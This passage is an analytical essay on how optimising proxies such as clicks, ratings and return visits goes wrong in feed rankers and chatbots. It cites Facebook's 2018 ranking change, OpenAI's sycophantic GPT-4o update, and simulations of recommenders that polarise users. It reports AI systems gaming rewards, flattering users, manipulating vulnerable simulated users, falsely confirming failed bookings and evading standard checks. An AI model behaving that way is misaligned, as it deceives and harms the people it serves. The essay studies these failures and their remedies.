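| 60 | 48 | 30 |
| 120 | 96 | 0 |

A ranker that relies on the linear trend keeps extending sessions past the peak at 60 minutes. The error doesn't show up in the old logs because they contain hardly any two-hour sessions.

In this example one curve applies throughout, and the engineers approximated it too simply. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases where the relationship changes at some point, such as a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed for. Similarly, opening an app may show interest at five times a day but a compulsion to check it at 60. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind of failure harder to anticipate than noise, because everything looks normal until stronger optimization takes the system out of its usual range.

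### Acting on a correlate that is not a cause

Suppose a quarter of a site's new users are enthusiasts. They follow at least 20 accounts in their first week, and 60% of them stay for six months. The rest follow fewer accounts, and 20% of them stay, so overall retention is 30%. Engineers notice the pattern and reward the ranker for getting people to follow accounts. The ranker fills the feed with suggestions until everyone follows at least 20. Using the old data, the engineers forecast that retention will double to 60%, but it stays at 30%, because following many accounts was a sign of enthusiasm and didn't cause it.

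In this example, the count of followed accounts is exact and no values are extreme. The proxy also no longer separates enthusiasts from everyone else, so it stops working as a measurement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for chatbots. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a model trained to predict human ratings may learn to give longer answers higher scores. If it does, a chatbot trained on its predictions writes longer answers that are no better. In the surrogate paradox, described earlier, the outcome gets worse while the proxy improves.

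### Gaming by people who make content

People who make posts and videos want an audience, so they learn what the ranker rewards. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. People bred cobras to collect the bounty, and the country ended up with more cobras. The equivalent on a feed is a post that ends "comment YES if you agree". If a ranker gives weight to comments because they usually indicate interest, such a post moves up without being any more interesting, and other creators have to copy it or lose their places.

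A/B tests are bad at detecting how creators change their posts to suit a new ranking formula. When a platform tests the formula on 1% of users, a creator's total audience barely changes, so the creator has little reason to post differently. That incentive appears only after the platform launches the formula for everyone, and by then there is no comparison group that still sees posts made under the old formula.

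A ranker could also raise its own score by changing its users, which is the subject of the next section.

### When the target omits something people value

A proxy can fail even if it is measured exactly and nobody games it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who values several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in an optimizer's target. In their example, a recommender's designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally. These compete for limited attention and screen space, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The target includes only revenue and engagement quality. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

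Suppose the feed starts in random or chronological order, which gives 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being. These amounts and the path below are invented, but they satisfy the constraint.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
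| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, optimising the proxy raises the total from 16 to 20, but by the late stage all of that gain is gone. The final step raises the proxy by 1% but lowers the total by 12%.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. They also proved that optimizing any fixed, incomplete target can eventually push total value below any level one cares to name. That much stronger result depends on several assumptions:

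- More of each attribute is always better, but it uses up a limited resource.
- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, because trade-offs get worse as they go on.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.
- The optimizer continues until it reaches the highest possible proxy score, or raises the score without limit.

In the table, the omitted attributes can't go below zero, so the loss is limited.

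The model overstates the risk for real feeds in one respect. In the model, lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the target. But if a real feed makes its community miserable, people may leave, and revenue then falls too. A retention target reflects such losses, but not harms that people put up with or don't notice.

### Rewarding the means instead of the end

People usually return to a service to get something done, so a return visit is often a means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards that give credit to means as well as ends. Their main example has three states:

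- **The common state** has a reward of 0. At each step, a system trying to leave has a small chance of reaching the means.
- **The means** has a reward of −1. The system can stay there or move on to the end.
- **The end** has a large reward, M. The system always goes back to the common state afterwards.

If M is 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step, a system that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, plus one at the means and one at the end. The average cycle therefore takes 102 steps and earns −1 + 100 = 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible result.

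Now suppose the proxy gives the means a reward of 5 and is correct everywhere else. Under the proxy, a full cycle earns 5 + 100 = 105, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5 per step.

| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the means | 5 | −1 |
| Keep moving on to the end | 1.03 | 0.97 |

The system that maximizes the proxy gets the worst possible true result. A much smaller error in the proxy would lead to the same result. In the long run, staying with the means earns more proxy reward than moving on whenever the proxy's reward for the means is above about 0.99, which is less than 1% of the reward for the end.

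In a feed, the means could be a return visit and the end a met need, such as finding a flat. This example doesn't come from Marklund and colleagues. Someone who has found a flat may not look for another for years, so the ranker gets one large reward and then none for a long time. If it gets a reward of 5 for every visit, its total is higher if it keeps the person searching.

Longer planning makes this worse. The next table compares the two choices for a system at the means, using the proxy reward and three discount factors:

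| Discount factor | Value of staying | Value of moving on | Choice | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 55 | Move on | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 102 | Move on | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 203 | Stay | −1 |

The short-sighted system moves on because a reward of 100 is one step away and it hardly counts the quiet period that follows. The far-sighted system counts that period in full, so it stays. The choice switches from moving on to staying at a discount factor of about 0.96. With the true reward, the same far-sighted system would value staying at −100 and moving on at 191, so planning ahead is harmless when the reward is right. A longer horizon corrects a ranker that ignores later effects, but it can't fix a reward for the wrong thing, and it gives small errors more steps to add up.

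One objection is that frustrated users leave. Suppose that after each visit, someone whose need is still unmet has a fixed probability of giving up, and then stays away as long as someone who has found a flat. If that probability is above about 4%, meeting the need scores higher even on the proxy. Rewarding return visits is therefore safer where people give up easily than where habit or friends keep them coming back.

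A system can learn the wrong target without anybody making an obvious mistake, because people choose things partly for what they lead to. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant that learns from her choices may infer that she loves vegetables. Marklund and colleagues proved that when people's choices reflect expected later rewards, a common method of learning from comparisons can treat the whole later value of a state as its immediate reward. Surrogates carry a similar risk because analysts select them for their ability to predict something valuable later.

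Something like this has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key. One system, trained on rewards learned from people, climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem about small errors only for the three-state example, and their applications outside games are hypothetical. They expect the same problem where the best states are hard to revisit but a poor state that usually leads to them is easy to repeat.

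The paper cites an older method that avoids this problem by rewarding progress. A simple version adds 5 to the reward when the system reaches a state that is only a means to the goal, and subtracts 5 when it leaves. Staying there earns nothing extra, and neither does leaving and returning, so the best policy doesn't change. Engineers still have to know which of their rewards are for means.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

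In 2018, Facebook changed its feed ranking to try to replace a poor proxy with a better one. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, Mosseri (2018) said the aim was more connection between people and less "consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but that the time would be more valuable. At the end of January, Fortune (2018) reported that changes to the feed had already cut time spent by roughly 5%.

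Facebook had a second motive, according to internal documents reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Under the new points system, a like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points for how close the people were to each other.

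The company had evidence for this approach. KEYT reported that the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. But respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and arguments between strangers also produce comments.

The change mostly worked by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Content shared by close connections was more trustworthy, and people found it more meaningful. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had dropped, and the company's data scientists later wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

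Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that autumn that the formula rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. If Facebook had counted each comment as significant, the comments would have been worth as much as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers. Peretti had a stake in the formula because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, but Facebook's researchers heard similar things from political parties. Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works". One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the change.

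The reaction emojis caused a related problem. Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that the fivefold weight applied to all the new emojis, including "love", so Facebook had not singled out anger. When the company cut the weight on anger to zero, people saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active. This suggests that the weight on anger had lowered the quality of what people saw without increasing their activity.

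Other fixes risked lowering the new metric, MSI. In 2020, Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares, a change that had reduced false content in early tests. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other posts. In her account of the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

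Facebook disputed the Journal's interpretation. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization in some way, and that the company had a team to deal with it. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change did not cause the world's divisions, many of which predate Facebook. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations, and argued that a company may reasonably reject a researcher's proposal if its side effects are worse than the problem. This general point is fair, but Clegg's examples concern vaccines and well-being, not the ranking weights.

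Outside research supports the complaint about content. In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw used Meta's data on American users from 2017 to 2019. Around the time of the update, engagement shifted towards less reliable news outlets, and people became more likely to engage with news that matched their politics. Shaw attributes this to the feed showing people more from like-minded connections. This assumes that the update affected news only in that way, but it also gave more weight to comments and reshares, which may explain part of the shift.

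There is much less evidence that the change altered people's opinions. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 US election that removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. Those users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but their beliefs and opinions didn't detectably change. The experiment couldn't measure the effect of parties writing angrier posts, because both groups used a site where parties had already adapted.

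### A chatbot update that won its tests

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of reward signals, so choosing the weights raises the same problem as it does for a feed. On 25 April 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update completely.

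In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI named an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the changes that contributed to a sycophantic model update. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

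OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the users in its A/B test liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Return visits might not have been a better target, since four employees told the New York Times that people in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily to the version that OpenAI released (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). OpenAI used return visits to compare finished versions, and there is no evidence that it trained the model on them. A longer test might have shown people tiring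 of the flattery. Still, in this case a downstream outcome agreed with the thumbs-up data, and both conflicted with the correct judgement of the people who had talked to the model.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. The company still valued return visits, which a spokesperson said show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That October, after a safer model was less popular with some users, an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

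### Remedies and their limits

Averaging two measures helps if their errors are independent. In the example of picking the top item out of 1,000, adding a second, equally noisy measure raises the winner's true value from 2.29 to 2.65. Averaging helps much less if both measures are wrong in the same way, as comments and angry reactions are when a post starts a fight. OpenAI's update also shows that adding a signal can weaken the influence of a better one.

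**Caps and constraints.** Facebook tried to demote posts that its systems judged to be bad by halving their scores. But according to Nieman Lab, a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put them at the top of the feed. A cap works better against huge scores. In the example with 10,000 candidates and rare inflated scores, if the ranker treats all scores above 9.9 as equal and picks at random among those items, about 100 accurately scored items tie with 10 inflated ones. The winner's average quality then rises from 5 to 9.5. With a cap of 9.99, the average is only 7.5, so the engineers need a good idea of how high accurate scores go.

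A constraint can stop the ranker from lowering something that the target omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if a system holds every omitted attribute fixed, a suitably designed proxy rises only when total value does. But it is hard to hold fixed things that nobody has listed or can measure. Even a penalty on a known problem can fail to work as intended, as Pinterest's first penalty for short views did.

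A designer can also re-estimate the target periodically as conditions change. In the four-attribute example, revenue and engagement quality are the right targets until all four attributes reach 5, and then the designer should stop or switch. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that updating works if the target always covers the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use, the optimizer doesn't waste resources, and the optimizer doesn't move too far between updates. Feeds often break the last condition because creators can adapt to a new formula long before the company has measured its effect on six-month retention.

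*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI systems should limit how hard they optimize, because nobody can tell in advance how much optimization will make a proxy fail. A ranker could do this by searching fewer candidates or by choosing at random among good ones. The effect depends on the kind of error. With ordinary noise, searching 10 items instead of 1,000 loses more than half of the top-ranked item's true value. With rare, huge errors, it raises that item's average quality from 6.83 to 9.05. A company can't easily tell which kind of error it has, because the two look alike except at extreme scores, where it has the least data.

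## Could a ranker that plans ahead learn to change its users?

In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argued that the way to maximize clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. On his account, the algorithms push people towards political extremes because people with extreme views tend to be more predictable. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

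Changing users can raise the reward of almost any ranker whose reward counts their later behaviour, and training methods have found ways to do this in simulations. There is no good public evidence on whether rankers on real platforms do it.

### When changing the user raises the reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew a causal influence diagram, a chart whose arrows show what can affect what. A recommendation affects how the user responds to it, and the response determines the reward. But the diagram also contains a longer path:

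recommendation → the user's opinions and interests → response to a later recommendation → later reward

The logs don't record opinions or interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The ranker has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

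A strictly myopic ranker gets no reward through the longer path, because the only reward it counts arrives before any change in the user's opinions can matter. A ranker with a long horizon can gain from the longer path. Suppose a left-wing reader clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, and that seeing a right-wing article makes the reader click on more left-wing ones afterwards. Showing one right-wing article costs 0.3 clicks now. If it raises the left-wing click rate by 1%, from 40% to 40.4%, each later left-wing article brings an extra 0.004 clicks, so it takes 75 of them to recover the cost. The required effect shrinks as the horizon grows (ignoring discounting):

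| Articles the ranker counts, including the right-wing one | Rise in the left-wing click rate that repays the cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | No rise is enough |
| 30 | 2.6% |
| 300 | 0.25% |
| 3,000 | 0.025% |

The guitar lesson in the earlier example depends on the same path. It ranks above the match report only because it gives some people a new interest. Kasirzadeh and Evans define a ranker as exploiting user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. In that world nobody would take up the guitar, so the match report would come first. A ranker that promotes the lesson because of the later visits therefore meets the definition, which covers any influence that increases the ranker's reward, even if the user would welcome it.

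### A recommender that polarized simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated influence that fewer people would welcome. Each simulated user received 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender got a reward of 1 for each click and used a discount factor of 0.999, so the last click counted almost as much as the first. The "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other sources.

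Each right-wing article multiplied a left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averaged above 1, with the chance capped at 75%. Right-wing users reacted to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists didn't react. This simplifies a real finding that social media users can become more partisan after seeing a lot of content from the other side.

The recommender, trained with Q-learning, treated left-wing users in three stages. In roughly the first quarter of the recommendations, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses revealed which way the user leaned. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing articles, which the users had become more likely to click on. Right-wing users got the mirror image, and the centrist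 user mostly got centrist articles. The same stages appeared with four users who were not in the training.

This strategy gets many more clicks if the reaction is large enough. If the factor were always 1.1, seven right-wing articles would take the strong-left user from 40% to the 75% ceiling. The whole session would then yield about 18 clicks, compared with 12 from showing left-wing articles throughout.

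In the actual simulation, however, a crude rule did about as well. It recommended at random for the first ten items, then kept to the source with the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the polarizing policy even though a less harmful one was nearly as good. But the polarizing policy's small advantage limits what the result implies for real platforms. Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately used a simple form of Q-learning that is certain to approach the best policy eventually. A large system that learns from noisy data might never find such a small gain.

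A company could also polarize people on purpose. In a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained recommenders on rewards designed to encourage them to manipulate simulated users. Sparr presents the work as a warning about future systems, not as proof that such manipulation happens now or is possible with current methods.

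### Myopic rankers move people too

A ranker with no incentive to change its users may still change them by accident. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared myopic and planning rankers on the same simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130°. Users with preferences in some parts of the circle chose more predictably, so a ranker could get more engagement from them.

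The rule for how preferences change came from an economic model in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to have. A user who expects the feed to be full of one kind of content would find it convenient to like that kind, but also gives weight to their current tastes.

The planning ranker moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one small region. The myopic ranker moved them the same way, but less far, even though it got no reward for doing so. It showed users more of what they were likely to choose at the time, which changed what they expected from the feed and so what they came to like.

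To judge these shifts, Carroll and colleagues needed a standard of comparison. One was the user's original preferences. The other was what they call "natural" preference shifts, meaning the preferences that the user would have developed with random recommendations. They then scored the chosen items by each set of preferences:

| Ranker | By preferences at the time | By original preferences | By "natural" preferences |
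|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, planning raised engagement by 31%, but the items users chose had no value by the users' original standards. The reward for the penalized versions weighted all three columns equally.

In this simulation, the penalty reduced engagement under the planning ranker by 30%, to below the level of the ordinary myopic ranker, although Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight.

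The researchers also tried to predict these shifts before deployment, using only the kind of data a platform has. They trained a model on 7,500 logged sequences of ten choices and used it to simulate the effect of each planning ranker. The model overestimated the unpenalized ranker's total score, giving 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33, but it still placed the penalized ranker well ahead. Prediction was easier than it would be in practice because the users were simulated and the researchers knew how preferences led to choices. They had also chosen a setting that rewarded manipulation.

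### How selection can undo myopia

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that setting the discount factor to zero can fail to remove the problem. The paper distinguishes absent incentives from hidden ones. An incentive is hidden when a behaviour would raise performance but the training method doesn't lead to it. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same.

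One experiment used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more now but lowers the next step's reward by 1. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. A myopic learner, which considers only its immediate reward, should defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

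Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still learned only from its immediate reward. But those that happened to cooperate scored higher when compared, so they were copied more. In large populations, cooperation often became the dominant behavior.

This happened even when each comparison covered only one step. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it's already getting the benefit. A similar correlation affected ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

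Another experiment used a toy news feed. Showing an article made a user more interested in its topic, and users who liked the top article visited more often. Selecting recommenders for accurate predictions made them accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and by more. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Below that level, selection led to less change than ordinary training.

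Companies also select among rankers. A team that tests many myopic rankers and keeps the one with the best monthly retention may keep one that happens to change its users in profitable ways, even if nobody designed it to plan ahead. This extrapolates from the experiments, and the selection would be much weaker than it was there, because a company compares a limited number of rankers and doesn't breed thousands of copies.

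Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called "context swapping", which rotates the learners among separate copies of the environment so that any later benefit from changing one copy goes to a different learner. Swapping mostly restored defection in the game but did not work well in the news feed.

### Whose theory of opinion?

In all of these simulations, the researchers chose the rule for how people change, and the rule determines which kind of influence pays:

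| Simulation | Assumed effect of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | An article from the other side makes partisans click more on their own side |
| Carroll and colleagues | People drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy |
| Krueger and colleagues | People become more interested in any topic they see |

Two of the rules predict opposite effects from showing right-wing news to a left-wing reader. Under one, the reader becomes keener on left-wing news, and under the other, on right-wing news. Each effect probably occurs in some people.

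People may also respond to the recommender itself. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models users who adapt to what a recommender is doing. Under some conditions, recommendations eventually stop directly affecting these users' opinions. Such users can be better off even though they consume less content.

### Would it work on a real platform?

A real effect could be too small for a ranker to learn. For the reader whose left-wing click rate rises by 1% after one right-wing article, the net gain over 300 articles is about 0.9 clicks. If people's total clicks over that period have a standard deviation of 100, an A/B test would need about 200,000 readers per group to detect the gain, according to the usual rule of thumb. By the same rule, the immediate difference between click rates of 40% and 10% takes about 30 showings of each article to detect.

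The largest platforms have enough readers for one such comparison. But a ranker has to estimate the effect for many kinds of article and reader, using logs in which many other things change. Large effects, such as the months-long podcast habits that Spotify's recommender predicts, are easier to learn. A ranker that plans ahead is therefore more likely to learn to start habits than to shift political opinions a little at a time.

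A simpler explanation for feeds full of extreme content is that people click on it immediately. In that case, a ranker would show it whether or not it made anyone more predictable. Supporting Russell's explanation would require showing that the ranker would promote extreme content less if the content didn't change people. Platforms can't switch off that effect, but they could train a myopic ranker and a planning ranker on the same data and look for content that only the planning ranker promotes, even though it gets fewer immediate clicks. Such content would be a sign of influence, but not necessarily harmful influence, since the test would pick up guitar lessons as well as propaganda.

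A change in someone's behaviour may only mean that the ranker has found an interest they already had. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how this could happen. If a feed shows too little of something people want, a temporary campaign that brings the feed closer to their tastes can raise engagement, even if the campaign was meant to discourage use. The ranker learns from those responses and keeps showing the content after the campaign ends. In the logs, this would look like a lasting change in what people want.

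The field evidence doesn't settle the question. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a field experiment in which recommendations raised consumption by more than exposure alone could explain. So recommendations do influence people, but someone can choose a film because a recommendation showed that it suited their tastes, without those tastes changing.

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse* (2023) measured how hard it is for users' preferences to change under Amazon's book recommendations, and looked for a trend over time. It used a biased subset of the data the recommender had, and even a clear trend could not show that Amazon's system was learning to keep users' preferences from changing. Outsiders seldom get better data. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that nearly all popular platforms keep their recommenders proprietary, and that companies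 have an incentive not to demonstrate manipulation by their own systems.

### Facebook's notification learner

One planning system that Facebook has described in detail decides whether to send someone a push notification. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) reports that the older system predicted clicks and other responses and combined the predictions in a weighted sum. For some types of notification, Facebook replaced it with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term value of sending each candidate notification and of dropping it. The system sends the notification if it estimates that sending is better by a large enough margin.

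The reward counts interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification. Facebook retrained the network every day on data from people who had received its choices, some of which were random. In an A/B test, the new system performed about as well as the old one at first and then did better. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and "meaningful interactions" but give no overall figure. A similar system for people who manage Facebook pages, trained on several weeks of data, improved daily, weekly and monthly measures without lowering notification quality.

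This system meets the basic conditions for user tampering. Its reward includes later activity, and its data include how people behaved after its own decisions. Getting people into the habit of opening the app would raise its reward. But it can only send or drop a notification, which gives it little control over what anyone believes. The penalty also discourages sending too many notifications, and a controller kept the overall send rate close to the old system's.

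The test doesn't establish that planning caused the gain, because the older system differed in other ways and the test didn't include a version of the new system that optimized only for immediate results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that reinforcement learning adds nothing to a supervised score if the user's current state doesn't help predict the next one. Facebook built a tool to check whether it does before training. If it does, planning could help, but the benefit could come from something as harmless as avoiding two notifications in the same hour.

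Gauci and colleagues did not measure whether users' preferences changed, and neither did the live tests of long-term rankers at Spotify, YouTube and Kuaishou. So there is public evidence that such systems raise activity, but almost none about how they affect what people want.

### Chatbots trained on simulated users

A ranker can only choose among existing items, while a chatbot can write whatever gets a good response. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in four settings:

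- In therapy-style chats, the model encouraged drug use, violence or theft when users wanted approval for it.
- When a booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, the model left out the risks and made them more likely to do it.
- In political conversations, the model agreed strongly with users, however extreme their views.

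The advice about smoking comes closest to user tampering. By assumption, users who tried the harmful thing enjoyed it and gave better ratings in the rest of the conversation, so the model gained by changing what they did. The therapy and political conversations lasted only one turn, so the model gained from immediate approval alone.

In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users gave good ratings to harmful replies. Their background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target them when the notes didn't mention gullibility.

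To see why such a small group is enough, suppose harmful encouragement adds 0.5 to a susceptible user's rating and takes 0.5 off anyone else's. Encouraging everybody would lower the average rating by 0.48, but encouraging only the susceptible 2% would raise it by 0.01. Training can still find this small gain because other users' ratings don't fall.

Williams and colleagues tried two main fixes. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same on them as the original.

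These conversations had a horizon of one or two steps. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm. Their experiments show that a short horizon doesn't prevent manipulation when the immediate feedback rewards it, as the flattering GPT-4o update also suggests. Williams and colleagues expect that planning would make manipulation worse with better training methods, but their experiments don't show this.

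El and Zou (2025) later found similar trade-offs in *Moloch's Bargain*, where they trained language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media audiences. Sales rose 6.3%, with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. Vote share rose 4.9%, with 22.3% more disinformation, and social media engagement rose 7.5%, with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

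All of these audiences were language models, which may be easier to fool than people, or easy to fool in different ways. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often have quirks that training can exploit, such as agreeing with a chatbot's mistakes. Better simulators would make such experiments more informative and make it easier to train over longer conversations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) cites several recent projects that train assistants over many turns with simulated users.

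*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with real participants in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measure how often models use manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. The results can show how a finished model affects people, but not whether it learned that behavior from training on user feedback.

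### What the remedies give up

**A shorter horizon** removes the reward for changing people, but it also ranks the match report above the guitar lesson again. A horizon of one session would be a compromise that leaves little time for a change in opinion to increase the ranker's reward, although the simulated users in the polarization experiment changed within 30 recommendations. A ranker that doesn't plan ahead can also still change people by accident.

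**A penalty on shifts** lets the ranker keep planning. In the guitar example, the lesson is worth 0.70 clicks and the match report 0.20, so the lesson stays first unless the penalty exceeds 0.50. The engineers have to choose the size of the penalty and the baseline for measuring shifts. Random recommendations are a practical baseline, but it isn't obvious why users should be compared with the people they would become after months of random videos.

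*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes a budget that limits how far a system may move someone's preferences, both in a single step and in total. The budget also needs a baseline, and the paper acknowledges that the right one depends on a person's culture and stage of development. For example, a teenager's preferences may normally shift by an amount that would be alarming in an adult.

**Path-specific objectives** remove the reward for one kind of influence and leave the rest. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give the example of a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path. An ordinary learner pushes the person into a river, because the short path is worth 10 and the long one only 1. A path-specific objective instead calculates the reward as though the person will stay where they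 are now. Pushing then earns nothing, so the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot can still use the short path.

For a feed, the designers would mark users' interests as "delicate", meaning that the ranker should not use them as a means to a reward. They would then score each recommendation as though it had no effect on those interests. If someone takes up the guitar because of a friend, the ranker can then offer lessons, but it gets no credit for getting someone to take up the guitar. In the earlier example, the lesson would score 0.10, the same as under a myopic ranker.

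Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the toy news feed from Krueger and colleagues. They treated users' interests as delicate but let the recommender gain from loyalty, because they considered it fine to earn repeat visits through good service. Interests changed less, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. So this method can keep the part of the long-term benefit that comes from serving people's existing tastes well.

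Interests still shifted because people in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations had some effect. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions. But they also describe an unstable case, where the content a person currently finds most interesting would also radicalize them.

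The method also requires a causal model of how recommendations affect interests and how interests affect behaviour. Experiments alone can't provide all the estimates this model needs for effects that take more than one step. Farquhar and colleagues could calculate them because they had written the simulation.

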